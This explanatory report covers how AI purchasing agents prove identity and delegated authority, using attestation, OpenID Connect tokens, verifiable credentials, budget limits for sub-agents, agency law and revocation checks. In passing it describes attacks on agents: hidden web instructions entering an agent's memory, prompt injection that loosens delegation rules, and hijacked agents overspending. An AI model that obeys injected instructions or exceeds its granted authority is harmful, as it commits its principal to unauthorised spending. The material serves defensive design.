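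| Turn 3 | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

The supplier could check such a proof almost instantly, but the agent would need about 160 seconds to create all five. That might be acceptable for a weekly order of shaft seals, but not for an agent that makes hundreds of calls an hour. The proof also grew by about 250 KB with each step, although the paper's appendix gives a constant size of 150–250 KB. At that rate, the proof for a hundred-turn conversation would be about 25 MB.

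The face check has a more serious weakness. The proof does not cover the camera or the neural network, and shows only that the agent's software had two similar lists of numbers. An attacker who controlled the machine could enter the stored template twice and get a perfect match with no one in front of the camera. A thief who copied the key, the program and the configuration file could therefore probably pass as the owner. Lin and colleagues include attackers who control the machine among the threats BAID should resist.

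### AgentDID

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, don't try to prove anything about the agent's program. Instead, an issuer examines the agent before giving it a credential, and each verifier runs a short test before doing business with it. Setting up an agent takes five steps:

1. The controller, meaning the party that sets up the agent, generates two key pairs and registers a DID on a blockchain. An administrative key controls changes to the DID document, and an operational key lets the agent sign messages.
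2. The agent sends the issuer a signed list of claims about itself. To check who controls it, the issuer consults a registry or a website whose ownership it can verify, and obtains a signed confirmation from the controller.
3. To check the language model, the issuer sends a new prompt and looks for a watermark in the answer. The watermark is a hidden pattern that only the model's developer can insert but anyone can detect.
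4. The issuer sends test queries to each tool that the agent claims to have. It can also run standard benchmarks and include the scores in the credential.
5. The issuer signs credentials for the claims that pass.

A verifier later checks these credentials with the usual random challenge, then runs two tests of the agent's current state, a readiness probe and a context check. The readiness probe might require the agent to summarise a text, look up the date and compute the text's hash within a time limit. For the context check, both parties hash their record of the conversation so far and compare the hashes. A mismatch would reveal, for example, that the agent had restarted and lost its memory.

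Xu and colleagues tested the system on a 24-core server and a public test network for the Ethereum blockchain, with Alibaba's Qwen models accessed through an API. Over 100 registrations, creating a DID took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost $0.88 at typical prices on the main network. At the same prices, registering an agent in BAID would cost about $7.70, because it uses almost nine times as much of the blockchain's computing capacity.

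A complete check of one agent by another took about 13.5 seconds. Checking the credentials took roughly 6.5 seconds, mostly waiting for the blockchain, and the readiness probe took about as long. Throughput rose from 0.07 checks per second with one pair of agents to 3.25 with fifty pairs. The time per check stayed roughly constant, but fifty pairs is a small test for a system intended for millions of agents.

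Xu and colleagues describe checks on the controller, model and tools, but their experiment didn't test them. The issuer in the prototype inserts the applicant's DID into a template and signs it. The security proof assumes an honest issuer and a secure watermark. Even a perfect watermark would only show which model wrote one answer. An agent could forward the issuer's prompt to the model it claims to use and do the rest of its work with a cheaper one.

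AgentDID adds information about the agent but does little to prevent someone else from using its keys, because the prototype keeps them in a local file. A thief with that file could present the credentials, and could pass the readiness probe with any agent that has similar tools.

### Models, prompts and memory

The program in an AI agent can be quite simple. In Kasselman and colleagues' account, it sends text to a language model, calls whatever tool the model selects, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the task is done. A careful purchasing agent and a reckless one could run the same program and differ only in the model, the prompt and the memory, which the program handles as data.

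The model often runs on another company's servers, as it did in the Jin, Lin and Xu prototypes. A proof about the local program can then show, at best, that the program contacted the right server and used the reply, but not which model produced it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a provider can secretly replace the advertised model with another, and customers who see only the output have trouble detecting the change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines the same risk among "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to well-known models.

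BAID tries to prove at least that a reply came from the right server. The agent records its encrypted connection to the model provider, and the proof confirms that the server's certificate is valid and that the reply decrypts correctly. Lin and colleagues give no separate measurements for this step. In the design as they describe it, whoever runs the agent could also make up a reply, encrypt it and include it in the record, because both ends of the connection share the same encryption keys.

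Prompts are easier to cover, because they are short and change less often. BAID would detect a change to a prompt stored in the configuration file. But every legitimate edit would require an update on the blockchain, which would cost about $2 at the prices Xu and colleagues used.

An agent's memory changes with every message, so a hash of that memory is out of date after the next message. BAID's chain of proofs can show that the memory grew step by step from recorded inputs, but not that those inputs were safe. If agent-31 reads a web page with hidden instructions, those instructions enter its memory and the chain is still valid.

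Omega covers the model and the prompt because it runs everything on protected hardware, which requires access to the model's weights. A pump maker that rents a closed model doesn't have the weights, so only the provider could attest which model is running. Otsuka and colleagues also describe SVIP, a research protocol that uses a model's internal calculations to show which model produced an output, but it too would need the provider's cooperation.

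A key in a hardware module and a wallet that enforces the spending limit would probably be enough for a €3,800 purchase of shaft seals. Attestation makes more sense for an agent that many strangers rely on, especially if its developer is willing to publish the relevant code.

| Tie | What it proves | What the verifier must trust | Main remaining attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a wallet or hardware module | Someone with access to the key approved the message | The wallet or chip, and the principal's word for where the key is | Taking over the agent and having the wallet sign false orders |
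| SPIFFE certificate | The platform recently checked the process against registered conditions | The operator's server, the operating system and the cloud provider | Using a stolen key before it expires, or falsifying the checks from within the machine |
| Remote attestation | A particular program started in a genuine enclave and controls this key | The chip maker or cloud provider, and whoever audited the code | Physical and side-channel attacks, or harmful data fed to the genuine program |
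| Binding Agent ID | The registered program and configuration produced this result | The proof system, the blockchain, the identity check, and the camera and its software | Reusing the stored face template, or inventing the model's replies |
| AgentDID | An issuer approved the claims, and the agent passed a fresh test | The issuer, the controller and the watermark | Copying the key file, or switching models after the credential is issued |

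## How does an agent prove whom it acts for?

A key locked inside a chip can show which software sent an order, but not whether the pump maker authorized that software to buy for it. The quickest way for an agent to act for someone is to log in as that person. Suppose the purchasing manager had an account on the supplier's website and gave agent-31 the username and password. The agent could order the shaft seals within a minute, and the order would look to the supplier like an ordinary order from the manager.

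### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that uses its principal's login is impersonating the principal. In delegation, the agent instead presents its own identity and a limited grant of authority from the principal. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the standards body behind the login system OpenID Connect, reports that agents often impersonate their users and calls the resulting gap in the logs "a black hole for accountability and forensics".

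The supplier's log can show that the manager's password was used, but not who used it. An order for 400 seals that arrives at two in the morning could have come from the manager, agent-31, an attacker who has hijacked agent-31, or a thief with the password. The manager can deny placing it, and the log can't show whether that is true. The pump maker may keep better logs, but the supplier has little reason to trust them in a dispute. A shared login also lets the agent do everything the manager can, such as changing the delivery address. To stop the agent, the manager would have to change the password.

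Impersonation can also hide what an agent cannot do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's level of access. The agent reads only text, so it misses a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat attached to the agent's diagnosis. If the login had identified the agent as text-only, the portal could have flagged the video for a human to review.

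OAuth lets users grant access without sharing passwords, but an agent that simply replays its user's token is still impersonating the user, as Otsuka and colleagues note. A token exchange avoids this. The agent sends the authorization server its own credential and the user's token, and receives a new token that names both parties:

```json
{
  "sub": "purchasing-manager@pumpmaker.example",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-31" },
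  "aud": "supplier.example",
  "scope": "orders:create"
}
```

The outer `sub` identifies the person who granted the authority, and `act` (for "actor") identifies the agent using it. A service that stores both can later distinguish the agent's orders from the manager's, and can block agent-31 without locking out the manager. Agents that operate a browser by clicking on the screen skip this procedure because they use whatever session is already open.

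### Three tokens

South and colleagues want a service to be able to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has permitted the action. They build on OpenID Connect, which many "log in with" buttons use. The organisation that runs the login, called an OpenID Provider, authenticates the user and signs an ID token, a short statement about who has logged in.

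In their framework, the purchasing manager would log in and receive an ordinary ID token, *U*. The manager would then register agent-31 with the provider, which would issue an ID token for the agent, *A*. A vendor could automate this registration whenever a customer creates an agent. Finally, the manager would issue a delegation token, *D*, that refers to *U* and *A*.

| Token | What it contains | Who signs it |
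|---|---|---|
| User's ID token, *U* | Information about the person | The OpenID Provider |
| Agent's ID token, *A* | An identifier for the agent, and optionally its documentation, abilities, limits and links to other systems | The OpenID Provider |
| Delegation token, *D* | References to *U* and *A*, the limits of the grant, its expiry date, and optionally the agent's goal and an address for audit logs | The user |

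With hashes as the references, the manager's signature *s* would be:

*D* = (*H*(*U*), *H*(*A*), limits, expiry date)

*s* = Sign(manager's private key, *H*(*D*))

If agent-32 tried to use the grant with its own ID token, *A′*, the hash of *A′* would not match the one in *D*.

The paper is inconsistent about who signs *D*. In the main text the user signs it, but in an appendix the provider issues the delegation token. If the manager signs, the provider can't produce the signature, but the manager needs a private key and the supplier needs a reliable source for the matching public key. If the provider signs, the manager only has to click "approve", but the supplier has to trust the provider's record of that click. Most people have never managed a private key, so in practice the provider is more likely to sign.

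A supplier that received the three tokens would check them roughly as follows:

1. It checks the provider's signatures on *U* and *A* and confirms that both tokens are still valid.
2. It hashes *U* and *A* and compares the results with the hashes in *D*.
3. It checks the signature and expiry date on *D*, and looks up whether the manager has revoked the grant.
4. It compares the order with the limits in *D*.
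5. It sends the agent a fresh challenge to sign, because anyone could have copied the tokens.

The supplier might have a sales agent registered with a different provider. South and colleagues describe how the two agents could authenticate each other. The sales agent asks the pump maker's provider to validate agent-31's tokens. Because the sales agent isn't registered with that provider, the provider first checks the sales agent's credentials with the supplier's provider. The sales agent then presents its own credential to agent-31. This works only if the two providers have already agreed to recognise each other.

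The framework starts from a human user, so it is incomplete when the principal is a company. The manager's ID token shows who the manager is, but not that the manager may commit the pump maker to €5,000. The credential in the running example avoids this problem because the company signs it. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes another solution, in which a company keeps one versioned record of what its employees and agents may do. The system checks this record whenever someone relies on an agent's authority.

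### Turning instructions into limits

A manager might tell an agent to "buy parts for the spring overhaul, but nothing too expensive". No supplier's software could enforce an instruction that vague. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate such instructions into formal rules, which the user corrects and approves. The manager's instruction might become a list of part numbers and a spending cap of €5,000.

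One recommendation is to place these rules mainly on resources, such as files, websites and accounts, because software can list resources more easily than it can recognise every action that belongs to a task. The agent can still follow the original wording as guidance, but the rules on resources continue to apply even if an attacker tricks the model.

The translation is a weak point. The model can misread the instruction, the user can miss a mistake in a long list, and an attacker might use prompt injection to obtain looser rules than the user wanted. South and colleagues acknowledge these risks and leave tests of the translation to future work. Some rules also depend on the other party to enforce them. If the supplier ignores the spending limit in the token, only the agent's own compliance prevents overspending.

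### OpenID Connect or verifiable credentials?

Verifiable credentials could carry the same information. South and colleagues compare the two approaches:

| | OpenID Connect | Verifiable credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the user | A central OpenID Provider | Any issuer that the verifier accepts |
| Existing software | Well-tested tools for renewing and revoking tokens and restricting them to one service | Developers must rebuild many of these functions at scale |
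| Effort per use | The user may have to sign in separately for each service | The verifier checks signatures and may have to consult a distributed ledger |
| Privacy | The provider can see which services the agent uses | The holder can disclose only the claims a service needs |

South and colleagues chose OpenID Connect mainly because many services already support it. They concede that verifiable credentials alone could suffice, with less overhead and more privacy. As a compromise, they propose a hybrid in which an agent's ID token contains a verifiable credential with further details, or a credential contains both the ID and delegation tokens.

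OpenID Connect makes sense inside a company, where one login system already covers the employees and their software. South's 2025 paper also finds that existing OAuth tools work well within one organisation but may fall short across several. A verifiable credential suits the pump maker and its new supplier better, because they share no login provider.

### OIDC-A and KYA-OS

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) puts most of the information from the three tokens into one. After the user approves the delegation, the authorization server signs an ID token for the agent. This token must name the agent's type, model, provider and instance, and the party that most recently delegated authority to it. It can also contain attestation evidence.

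The main addition is a delegation chain, a list of every grant from the original user to the current agent. Each entry records the grantor, the recipient, the time, the permissions and the server that approved the grant. A service must confirm that the entries are in chronological order, that the recipient of each grant is the grantor of the next, that no grant exceeds the grantor's own permissions, and that it trusts each approving server. It must also enforce any further constraints, check any signatures on individual entries, and apply its own rules, such as a maximum chain length.

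However, the chain is optional, and its entries don't need to be signed individually. A supplier may therefore have to trust the final server alone for everything that happened earlier. OIDC-A is also one person's proposal, despite the phrase "standard extension" in its subtitle.

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) uses verifiable credentials instead. Despite its name, it is a specification for identity and delegation. The identity verification company Vouched developed it as MCP-I, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools. Vouched gave MCP-I to an industry standards group in March 2026, and the group renamed it KYA-OS in April. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) explains that the framework now extends well beyond MCP.

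In KYA-OS, agents have DIDs, and principals grant them authority through signed credentials with explicit limits. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Protocol Schemas* also include a proof that links each tool request and its response to an agent and a session. The delegation token alone shows that the agent had permission but not which actions it took.

The specification has three levels of conformance. The first accepts existing OpenID Connect identifiers and signed web tokens. Full DID checks, delegation credentials and revocation become mandatory at the second. A supplier told that an agent "supports KYA-OS" should therefore ask which level it meets. The foundation mentions early demonstrations in which agents bought goods for consumers, but its announcement gives no test results.

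Both proposals leave open how to document longer chains of delegation. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace an agent's authority back to the original person. New proposals continue to appear, including *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in July.

### Narrowing authority along a chain

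When an agent passes a job to a sub-agent, it should pass on no more authority than the job needs. A sub-agent that only compares prices doesn't need permission to place orders, and without that permission, an attacker who hijacks it can do less damage. Under the usual rule, known as scope attenuation, each grant of authority may narrow the one above it but never widen it.

An agent can ask an authorization server for a narrower token each time it creates a sub-agent. This keeps control in one place and makes revocation simpler, but every new sub-agent has to wait for the server. South describes two token formats, macaroons and Biscuits, that let an agent narrow its own token offline.

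A macaroon relies on HMAC, a hash that takes a secret key as well as a message. The issuer keeps a key *k* and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, grant). To add a restriction *r*, agent-31 computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *r*) and gives the sub-agent the grant, *r* and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The sub-agent can add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove *r* because it can't work out *s*₀ from *s*₁. Only someone with *k* can check the result, so a supplier would need help from the pump maker. Biscuits use public-key signatures, which any supplier with the issuer's public key can check.

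Offline tokens are harder to revoke. South warns that if the pump maker revokes agent-31's authority, there is no clear and immediate way to revoke the tokens agent-31 has already passed on.

### How €5,000 becomes €6,000

Suppose agent-31 hasn't spent anything yet. It creates three sub-agents to buy seals, bearings and couplings from different suppliers, and grants each of them €2,000. Every grant is narrower than the €5,000 above it, so all three pass the attenuation rule. They then place these orders:

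| Sub-agent | Limit | Order | What its supplier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | €2,000 | €1,900 | A valid chain and an order within the limit |
| Bearings | €2,000 | €1,800 | A valid chain and an order within the limit |
| Couplings | €2,000 | €1,700 | A valid chain and an order within the limit |
| Total | €6,000 | €5,400 | No supplier sees this row |

The pump maker has spent €400 more than it authorised, although every signature is genuine and every sub-agent stayed within its limit. Agent-31 still has its own €5,000 credential, so the four agents could spend €11,000 in total.

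Attenuation works for permissions that don't run out. If *S* is the set of files that agent-31 may read, and each sub-agent may read a subset *Sᵢ* ⊆ *S*, then all the subsets together still lie within *S*. Three sub-agents can't read a forbidden file by pooling their permissions. Money behaves differently because spending it uses it up. If *G* is the parent's budget and each of *n* sub-agents receives *gᵢ* ≤ *G*, then the rule guarantees only that

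*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *gₙ* ≤ *nG*.

For three sub-agents, that bound is €15,000. The pump maker is protected only if the grants total no more than *G*, and checking one chain at a time can't establish that.

Existing designs mostly leave this problem to other software. None of the chain checks in OIDC-A adds up the grants that one agent has made to several others. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegation between agents, sets a budget in each token, but only as a ceiling for that token, "not running balances", so the software that runs the agents has to enforce the total.

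### Dividing the budget

One solution is to divide the €5,000 before the sub-agents start spending. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests setting aside a reserve, typically 10–15%, and dividing the rest equally, in proportion to the difficulty of each task, or by negotiation. With a 10% reserve and an equal split, agent-31 would keep €500 and give each sub-agent €1,500. If the seals cost only €1,200, the unused €300 would return to the reserve, raising it to €800. The bearings agent could then draw €300 from the reserve to place its €1,800 order.

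Something other than Agent-31 should also check that the budgets it hands out add up, because a hijacked or confused agent could still hand out €2,000 three times. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running groups of agents, the surrounding software treats each sub-agent's budget as a loan from its parent and rejects any loan larger than the parent has left. When a sub-agent finishes, its loan returns to the parent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly leaves budget tracking to infrastructure that agents can't negotiate with.

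A divided budget still works if the sub-agents lose contact with one another, because each already has its own money. But it can block a purchase that the pump maker can afford. The couplings agent has €1,500 and can't place its €1,700 order until someone transfers another €200.

### Sharing a counter

Alternatively, the sub-agents can share one counter that starts at €5,000, and each has to reserve money from it before ordering. Reserving money for the seals lowers the counter to €3,100, and the bearings lower it to €1,300, which leaves too little for the €1,700 order for couplings. The sub-agents could keep their individual €2,000 limits, because the counter caps the total.

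Checking the balance and reserving the money must be one indivisible step. Otherwise two sub-agents could both see a balance of €1,300 and each spend €1,000. *Provable Authority* reserves the amount in this way and only then issues a credential for a single transaction. *FactGate* (2026) applies the same idea to data, using a shared ledger to track how much information a whole family of delegated tasks has revealed.

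The counter also has to be impossible to bypass, because it has no effect if suppliers accept the sub-agents' €2,000 credentials without checking it. The pump maker could make all three sub-agents sign their orders through the same wallet and use its running total as the counter, which would require no changes from the suppliers.

Network failures make counting harder. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a user authorises two paid actions and a coordinator assigns one each to workers A and B. B uses its allowance. A sends a payment request, but the network loses the reply. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and refunds its allowance, which B then spends. A's original payment then goes through, making three payments instead of two, even though each of the coordinator's calculations looked correct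 at the time.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until the system has authenticated proof of what happened. If proof never arrives, the system can write the allowance off but can't reuse it. They prove that this prevents overspending, provided every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules. When the network splits, agents on one side can't tell what those on the other have spent. Zhu and Wang show that the two sides therefore can't both safely keep spending from an undivided pool, so a group that must keep working offline needs a divided budget.

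For the pump maker, a shared counter in the wallet is probably the best choice. Three sub-agents on one company's servers will rarely lose contact, and a purchase that waits a few minutes does little harm.

### What a delegation credential shows in law

The law of agency deals with people and companies that act through others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that when an agent has authority to act and says whom it represents, the resulting contract is between that principal and the third party. If an agent places an order for a pump maker, the supplier would invoice the pump maker, not the agent.

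*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which draws on Australian law, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. Actual authority comes from the principal, and is express if the principal states it or implied if it follows from the agent's position, from custom, or from what an express task reasonably requires. Apparent authority, which Australian lawyers call ostensible authority, arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to believe that the agent has authority, and the third party reasonably relies on this.

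If these rules apply to AI agents, the pump maker's signed credential is good evidence of express authority to spend €5,000. It might also imply authority to arrange delivery. The credential is not conclusive, because someone who stole the pump maker's signing key could produce the same signature.

The €5,400 spent by the three sub-agents is a harder case. The pump maker authorised only €5,000, so at least part of the last order lacked actual authority. But if its credential allowed agent-31 to appoint sub-agents, each supplier saw a valid chain leading back to the pump maker and had no way of learning about the other orders. The pump maker would then probably have to pay all three. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that managing apparent authority is the principal's responsibility, which shifts the risk away from the third party. The pump maker therefore has a strong financial reason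 to cap the sub-agents' combined spending.

A credential can also restrict what a supplier may reasonably believe about an agent's authority. A shared password shows the supplier no spending limit, but a supplier that has just read a €5,000 limit in a credential can hardly claim it thought the agent was authorised to place an €8,000 order.

South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation reduces the need for apparent authority, because the supplier can check the grant instead of relying on appearances. This is convincing for an order that falls within a current grant. Disputes are more likely when it is unclear whether the grant is current or covers the order. If the pump maker revoked the credential on Tuesday morning and the supplier relied on a status check from Monday night, a court would still have to decide whether that reliance was reasonable.

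South and colleagues also suggest that authenticated delegation could serve as a security procedure under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the Act, if two parties agree on such a procedure and one fails to follow it, the other may be able to escape the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. The pump maker and its new supplier have not agreed on any procedure, so they would first need to include one in their terms of sale.

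### Where the law is unsettled

It isn't clear that an AI agent can be an agent in the legal sense. *AI agent agency* summarises the usual account, in which the principal indicates that the agent should act, the agent consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. Software can follow an instruction, but it is hard to say what its consent would mean.

Courts have so far been more inclined to treat software as a tool. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. On this view, the €5,400 of orders would be the pump maker's own, and it would be harder to argue that the sub-agents had exceeded their authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* reaches a similar result by arguing that apparent authority already covers chatbots,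 without any need to recognise them as legal persons.

A US appeals court also adopted the tool view in August 2026, when it lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's shopping assistant out of Amazon accounts. The court held that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The assistant works inside the user's own browser, so its access is close to impersonation in the technical sense, and the ruling gives companies little reason to switch to delegation. But the case concerned computer crime statutes, not contracts, so Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. The law firm ZwillGen (2026) notes that the decision leaves open who is responsible for what agents do online.

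According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a California statute prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The statute helps injured parties, but it doesn't determine which of the companies behind an agent should pay. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents.

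If the pump maker rents agent-31 from another company, that company might itself count as the pump maker's legal agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* considers this possibility for services that carry out transactions for customers. It adds that a customer can ratify, or approve afterwards, an unauthorised transaction. If the pump maker learned of the €400 overspend and fitted the couplings anyway, it would find it hard to refuse to pay for them.

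Human agents also give third parties an implied warranty that they have the authority they claim. A human buyer who exceeded that authority might have to compensate the supplier personally. Agent-31 has no money of its own, so if the pump maker is not liable, the supplier can recover nothing under the warranty unless a court extends it to the company that runs the agent.

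## How is a credential checked, and can an agent do it?

A supplier that ships an unauthorised order may have nobody to recover its money from, so it has reason to check agent-31's authority first. As well as verifying the signatures, the supplier has to check that the credentials are in date and haven't been revoked, decide whether it accepts the issuer, and compare the order with the authority granted.

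### The procedure

Suppose agent-31 orders the €3,800 worth of shaft seals on Tuesday morning. It sends a presentation *p* with two credentials inside. The pump maker signed the spending credential, *c*₁, and the business register signed the company credential, *c*₂. The supplier has just sent agent-31 a random number *n*, and the current time is *t*. A complete check then has eight steps:

1. Parse *p*, *c*₁ and *c*₂. Reject them if a required field is missing, if the type is not the one requested, or if the software doesn't know the vocabulary.
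2. Resolve the keys. Look up the DIDs of the agent, the pump maker and the register, and take the right key from each DID document. The pump maker and the register need keys meant for signing credentials, and the agent needs one meant for proving control of its DID.
3. Check the issuers' signatures, *s*₁ and *s*₂. Both Verify(pump maker's public key, *H*(*c*₁), *s*₁) and Verify(register's public key, *H*(*c*₂), *s*₂) must return "true".
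4. Check possession and freshness. The signature on *p* must match the agent's public key, and *p* must contain *n* and the supplier's own domain. The DID that signed *p* must be the subject of *c*₁. Then cross off *n*, so that nobody can use it again.
5. Check dates and revocation. For any dates a credential gives, `validFrom` ≤ *t* ≤ `validUntil` must hold, and neither issuer may have revoked its credential.
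6. Look up the issuer. The register must be on the supplier's list of issuers that it accepts for company identity, and the subject of *c*₂ must be the DID that issued *c*₁.
7. Compare the grant with the order. The credential must permit purchases, and the price must be in the right currency and within the limit.
8. Apply the supplier's own rules, then accept, refuse or hold the order.

The order of the steps can save work. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), an IETF specification awaiting publication, requires software to check a token's signature and expiry date before its revocation status, because downloading status information for a token that has already failed is usually pointless. For the same reason, a supplier might look up the issuer early and skip checking signatures from issuers it would never accept.

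Each step stops a different kind of attack:

| Step | Agent-31's order on Tuesday | What the step stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse | The credential is a `PurchasingMandate` with a limit in euros | Passing off another kind of credential as permission to spend |
| 2. Resolve keys | The pump maker's key-1 is current and meant for signing credentials | Signing with a key that the pump maker has replaced or keeps for another purpose |
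| 3. Issuers' signatures | Both are valid | Forging a credential, or changing 5000 to 50000 |
| 4. Possession and freshness | The number, the domain and the DID all match | Replaying Monday's message, forwarding an answer meant for another company, or using a credential without its key |
| 5. Dates and revocation | The credential runs until Thursday, and its status is "not revoked" | Using a stolen credential after the pump maker has withdrawn it |
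| 6. Issuer | The supplier accepts the register | Creating a DID with "pumpmaker" in it and signing oneself a grant |
| 7. Grant and order | €3,800 is less than €5,000 | Placing an order larger than the grant allows |
| 8. Own rules | The customer is new, so an employee confirms the delivery address by phone | Having goods sent to a thief's address with genuine credentials |

W3C's *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials* (2026), a draft by the organisation's security group, includes most of these attacks. It lists 40 threats, with possible responses and the limits of each response. For example, a random number prevents replay only if the software ties it to the right parties, which is why agent-31's answer includes the supplier's domain.

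The W3C draft deals with credentials for people, especially those that governments issue, and it assumes that the holder of a credential is also its subject. This is often untrue for agents. Agent-31 is the subject of the spending credential but only the holder of the company credential, so software written for people's credentials might reject the company credential or, worse, treat agent-31 as the company. W3C lists this confusion as a separate threat and advises anyone who allows delegation to add the extra parties to the model.

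The first threat on the list is that a verifier treats a valid signature as evidence that the claims are true. None of the first seven steps prevents this, and the supplier's rules help only if they require outside evidence, such as the phone call.

### Status lists

The spending credential can't contain its own current status, because the pump maker signed it on Monday and might withdraw it on Tuesday. The supplier could ask the pump maker about each credential, but the pump maker would then have to answer every query and would learn where its agents were shopping.

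A status list covers many credentials at once. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes the W3C's version, a long string of bits in which each credential usually has one bit. The bit is 0 if the credential is still good and 1 if the issuer has revoked it. The list has at least 131,072 entries, which take up 16 KB. If the issuer has revoked only a handful of credentials, the list is almost all zeros and compresses to a few hundred bytes.

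To check the spending credential, the supplier downloads the list from the address in `credentialStatus`. It verifies the issuer's signature on the list and confirms that the list records revocations, because an issuer may also publish a list of suspensions, which it can reverse. The supplier's software then decompresses the list and reads entry 412.

It is easy to read the wrong entry. Since 412 = 8 × 51 + 4, entry 412 is in byte 51, counting from zero. Longley and colleagues number the bits in each byte from the left, while Looker and colleagues number them from the right. If a program used the wrong convention on the pump maker's list, it would read entry 411 and might accept a revoked credential. Both specifications warn about such errors, and Looker and colleagues supply test data for catching them.

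If agent-31 has passed some of its authority to a sub-agent, the supplier needs to check the status of every grant in the chain. Otherwise the sub-agent could keep ordering after the pump maker revoked agent-31's credential.

The agent can also send the supplier a copy of the list, which saves a download. A thief couldn't alter that copy, because the issuer signed it, but could send one from before the revocation. The supplier should therefore set a maximum age for copies or, as Longley and colleagues allow, ignore them and download the latest list.

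Suppliers don't need to download the list again for every order. In the IETF version, the issuer can include an expiry time, after which nobody may rely on the list, and a `ttl` ("time to live"), which is how long verifiers should wait before looking for a new one. If the pump maker signs a new list every *u* hours and sets `ttl` to *u*, a revocation can take almost 2*u* hours to reach a supplier.

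Suppose the pump maker signs a new list every hour. It signs one at 14:00 and revokes the credential at 14:01, so the revocation first appears in the 15:00 list. A supplier that downloads the old list at 14:59 and keeps it for an hour will not see the revocation until 15:59, almost two hours after it happened. If the supplier counted the hour from the signing time, it would check again at 15:00. Looker and colleagues recommend counting from the download in ordinary cases, because this spreads the load on the server, and describe counting from the signing time as the method for critical uses.

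A dispute may depend on what the supplier could have known at a particular moment. Both specifications let issuers offer past versions of a list, so a court could check whether entry 412 was still 0 on Monday night. Looker and colleagues advise issuers not to offer this without a strong reason, because it would also let others trace a credential's history.

### Short lifetimes

The pump maker could instead issue credentials that expire before revocation is needed. It might give agent-31 a one-hour credential and replace it every hour until Thursday night, which would take 88 credentials. The supplier would then only have to check the dates. Looker and colleagues point out that regular reissuing adds to the burden on the issuer. The pump maker's signing system would also have to keep running all week, whereas any web server can host a status list.

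To compare the two methods, suppose a thief copies agent-31's private key and current credential at 10:00 on Monday, and the pump maker notices at 14:00. Let *D* be the four hours before it notices, *R* the 86 hours left until the original credential expires, *u* the interval between status lists, and *L* the lifetime of a short-lived credential.

| Arrangement | Longest time the thief can use the credential | With these figures |
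|---|---|---|
| Valid until Thursday, no status check | *R* | 86 hours |
| Valid until Thursday, new status list every day | *D* + 2*u* | 52 hours |
| Valid until Thursday, new status list every hour | *D* + 2*u* | 6 hours |
| One-day credentials | *L*, or *D* + *L* if the thief can obtain replacements | 24 or 28 hours |
| One-hour credentials | *L*, or *D* + *L* if the thief can obtain replacements | 1 or 5 hours |

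The times are invented, but the formulas show that a status list does nothing until the pump maker notices the theft. With hourly lists, that delay accounts for four of the six hours. A short lifetime limits the damage even if nobody notices, unless the thief has taken over the machine and can request new credentials. But a thief may need only a minute to place an order, so the €5,000 limit could matter more than either method.

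A status list also lets a supplier of physical goods check a credential again before shipping. If the thief orders at 11:00 on Monday and the seals are due to leave the warehouse on Tuesday, the supplier can recheck entry 412 before they go, find the revocation and call the pump maker. A one-hour credential would have expired by then whether or not anything was wrong, so the supplier would have to ask the agent for a new presentation.

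Replacing the stolen key in agent-31's DID document would also stop the thief, but suppliers that keep copies of DID documents would take time to notice the change.

The January 2026 version of W3C's threat model lists two more options. Status assertions are signed statements that the issuer regularly sends to the holder, who presents them with the credential. Cryptographic accumulators let a holder prove that a credential is valid without revealing anything else. Looker and colleagues say that accumulators don't yet scale well enough and have no standard, so a status list or a short lifetime is the realistic choice for now.

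### When a check can't be completed

On Tuesday morning, the server with the pump maker's status list might not respond. The supplier then doesn't know whether the credential is still good, but its software may be able to return only "true" or "false". If it returns "true", a thief can overload the server to get a revoked credential accepted. If it returns "false", anyone who overloads the server can stop the pump maker from buying anything.

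Looker and colleagues say that verifiers should reject a token if they can't complete its status check. W3C similarly recommends ending or restricting the transaction but acknowledges that this can deny service to honest users.

In the IETF draft *Heterogeneous Credential Verification for Workload and Agentic Systems*, Jiang, Wang and two colleagues at Huawei (2026) propose that verifiers classify each credential as valid, invalid or indeterminate. The verifier also records who produced the result, when, and how long it stays fresh. After that time, even a valid result becomes indeterminate.

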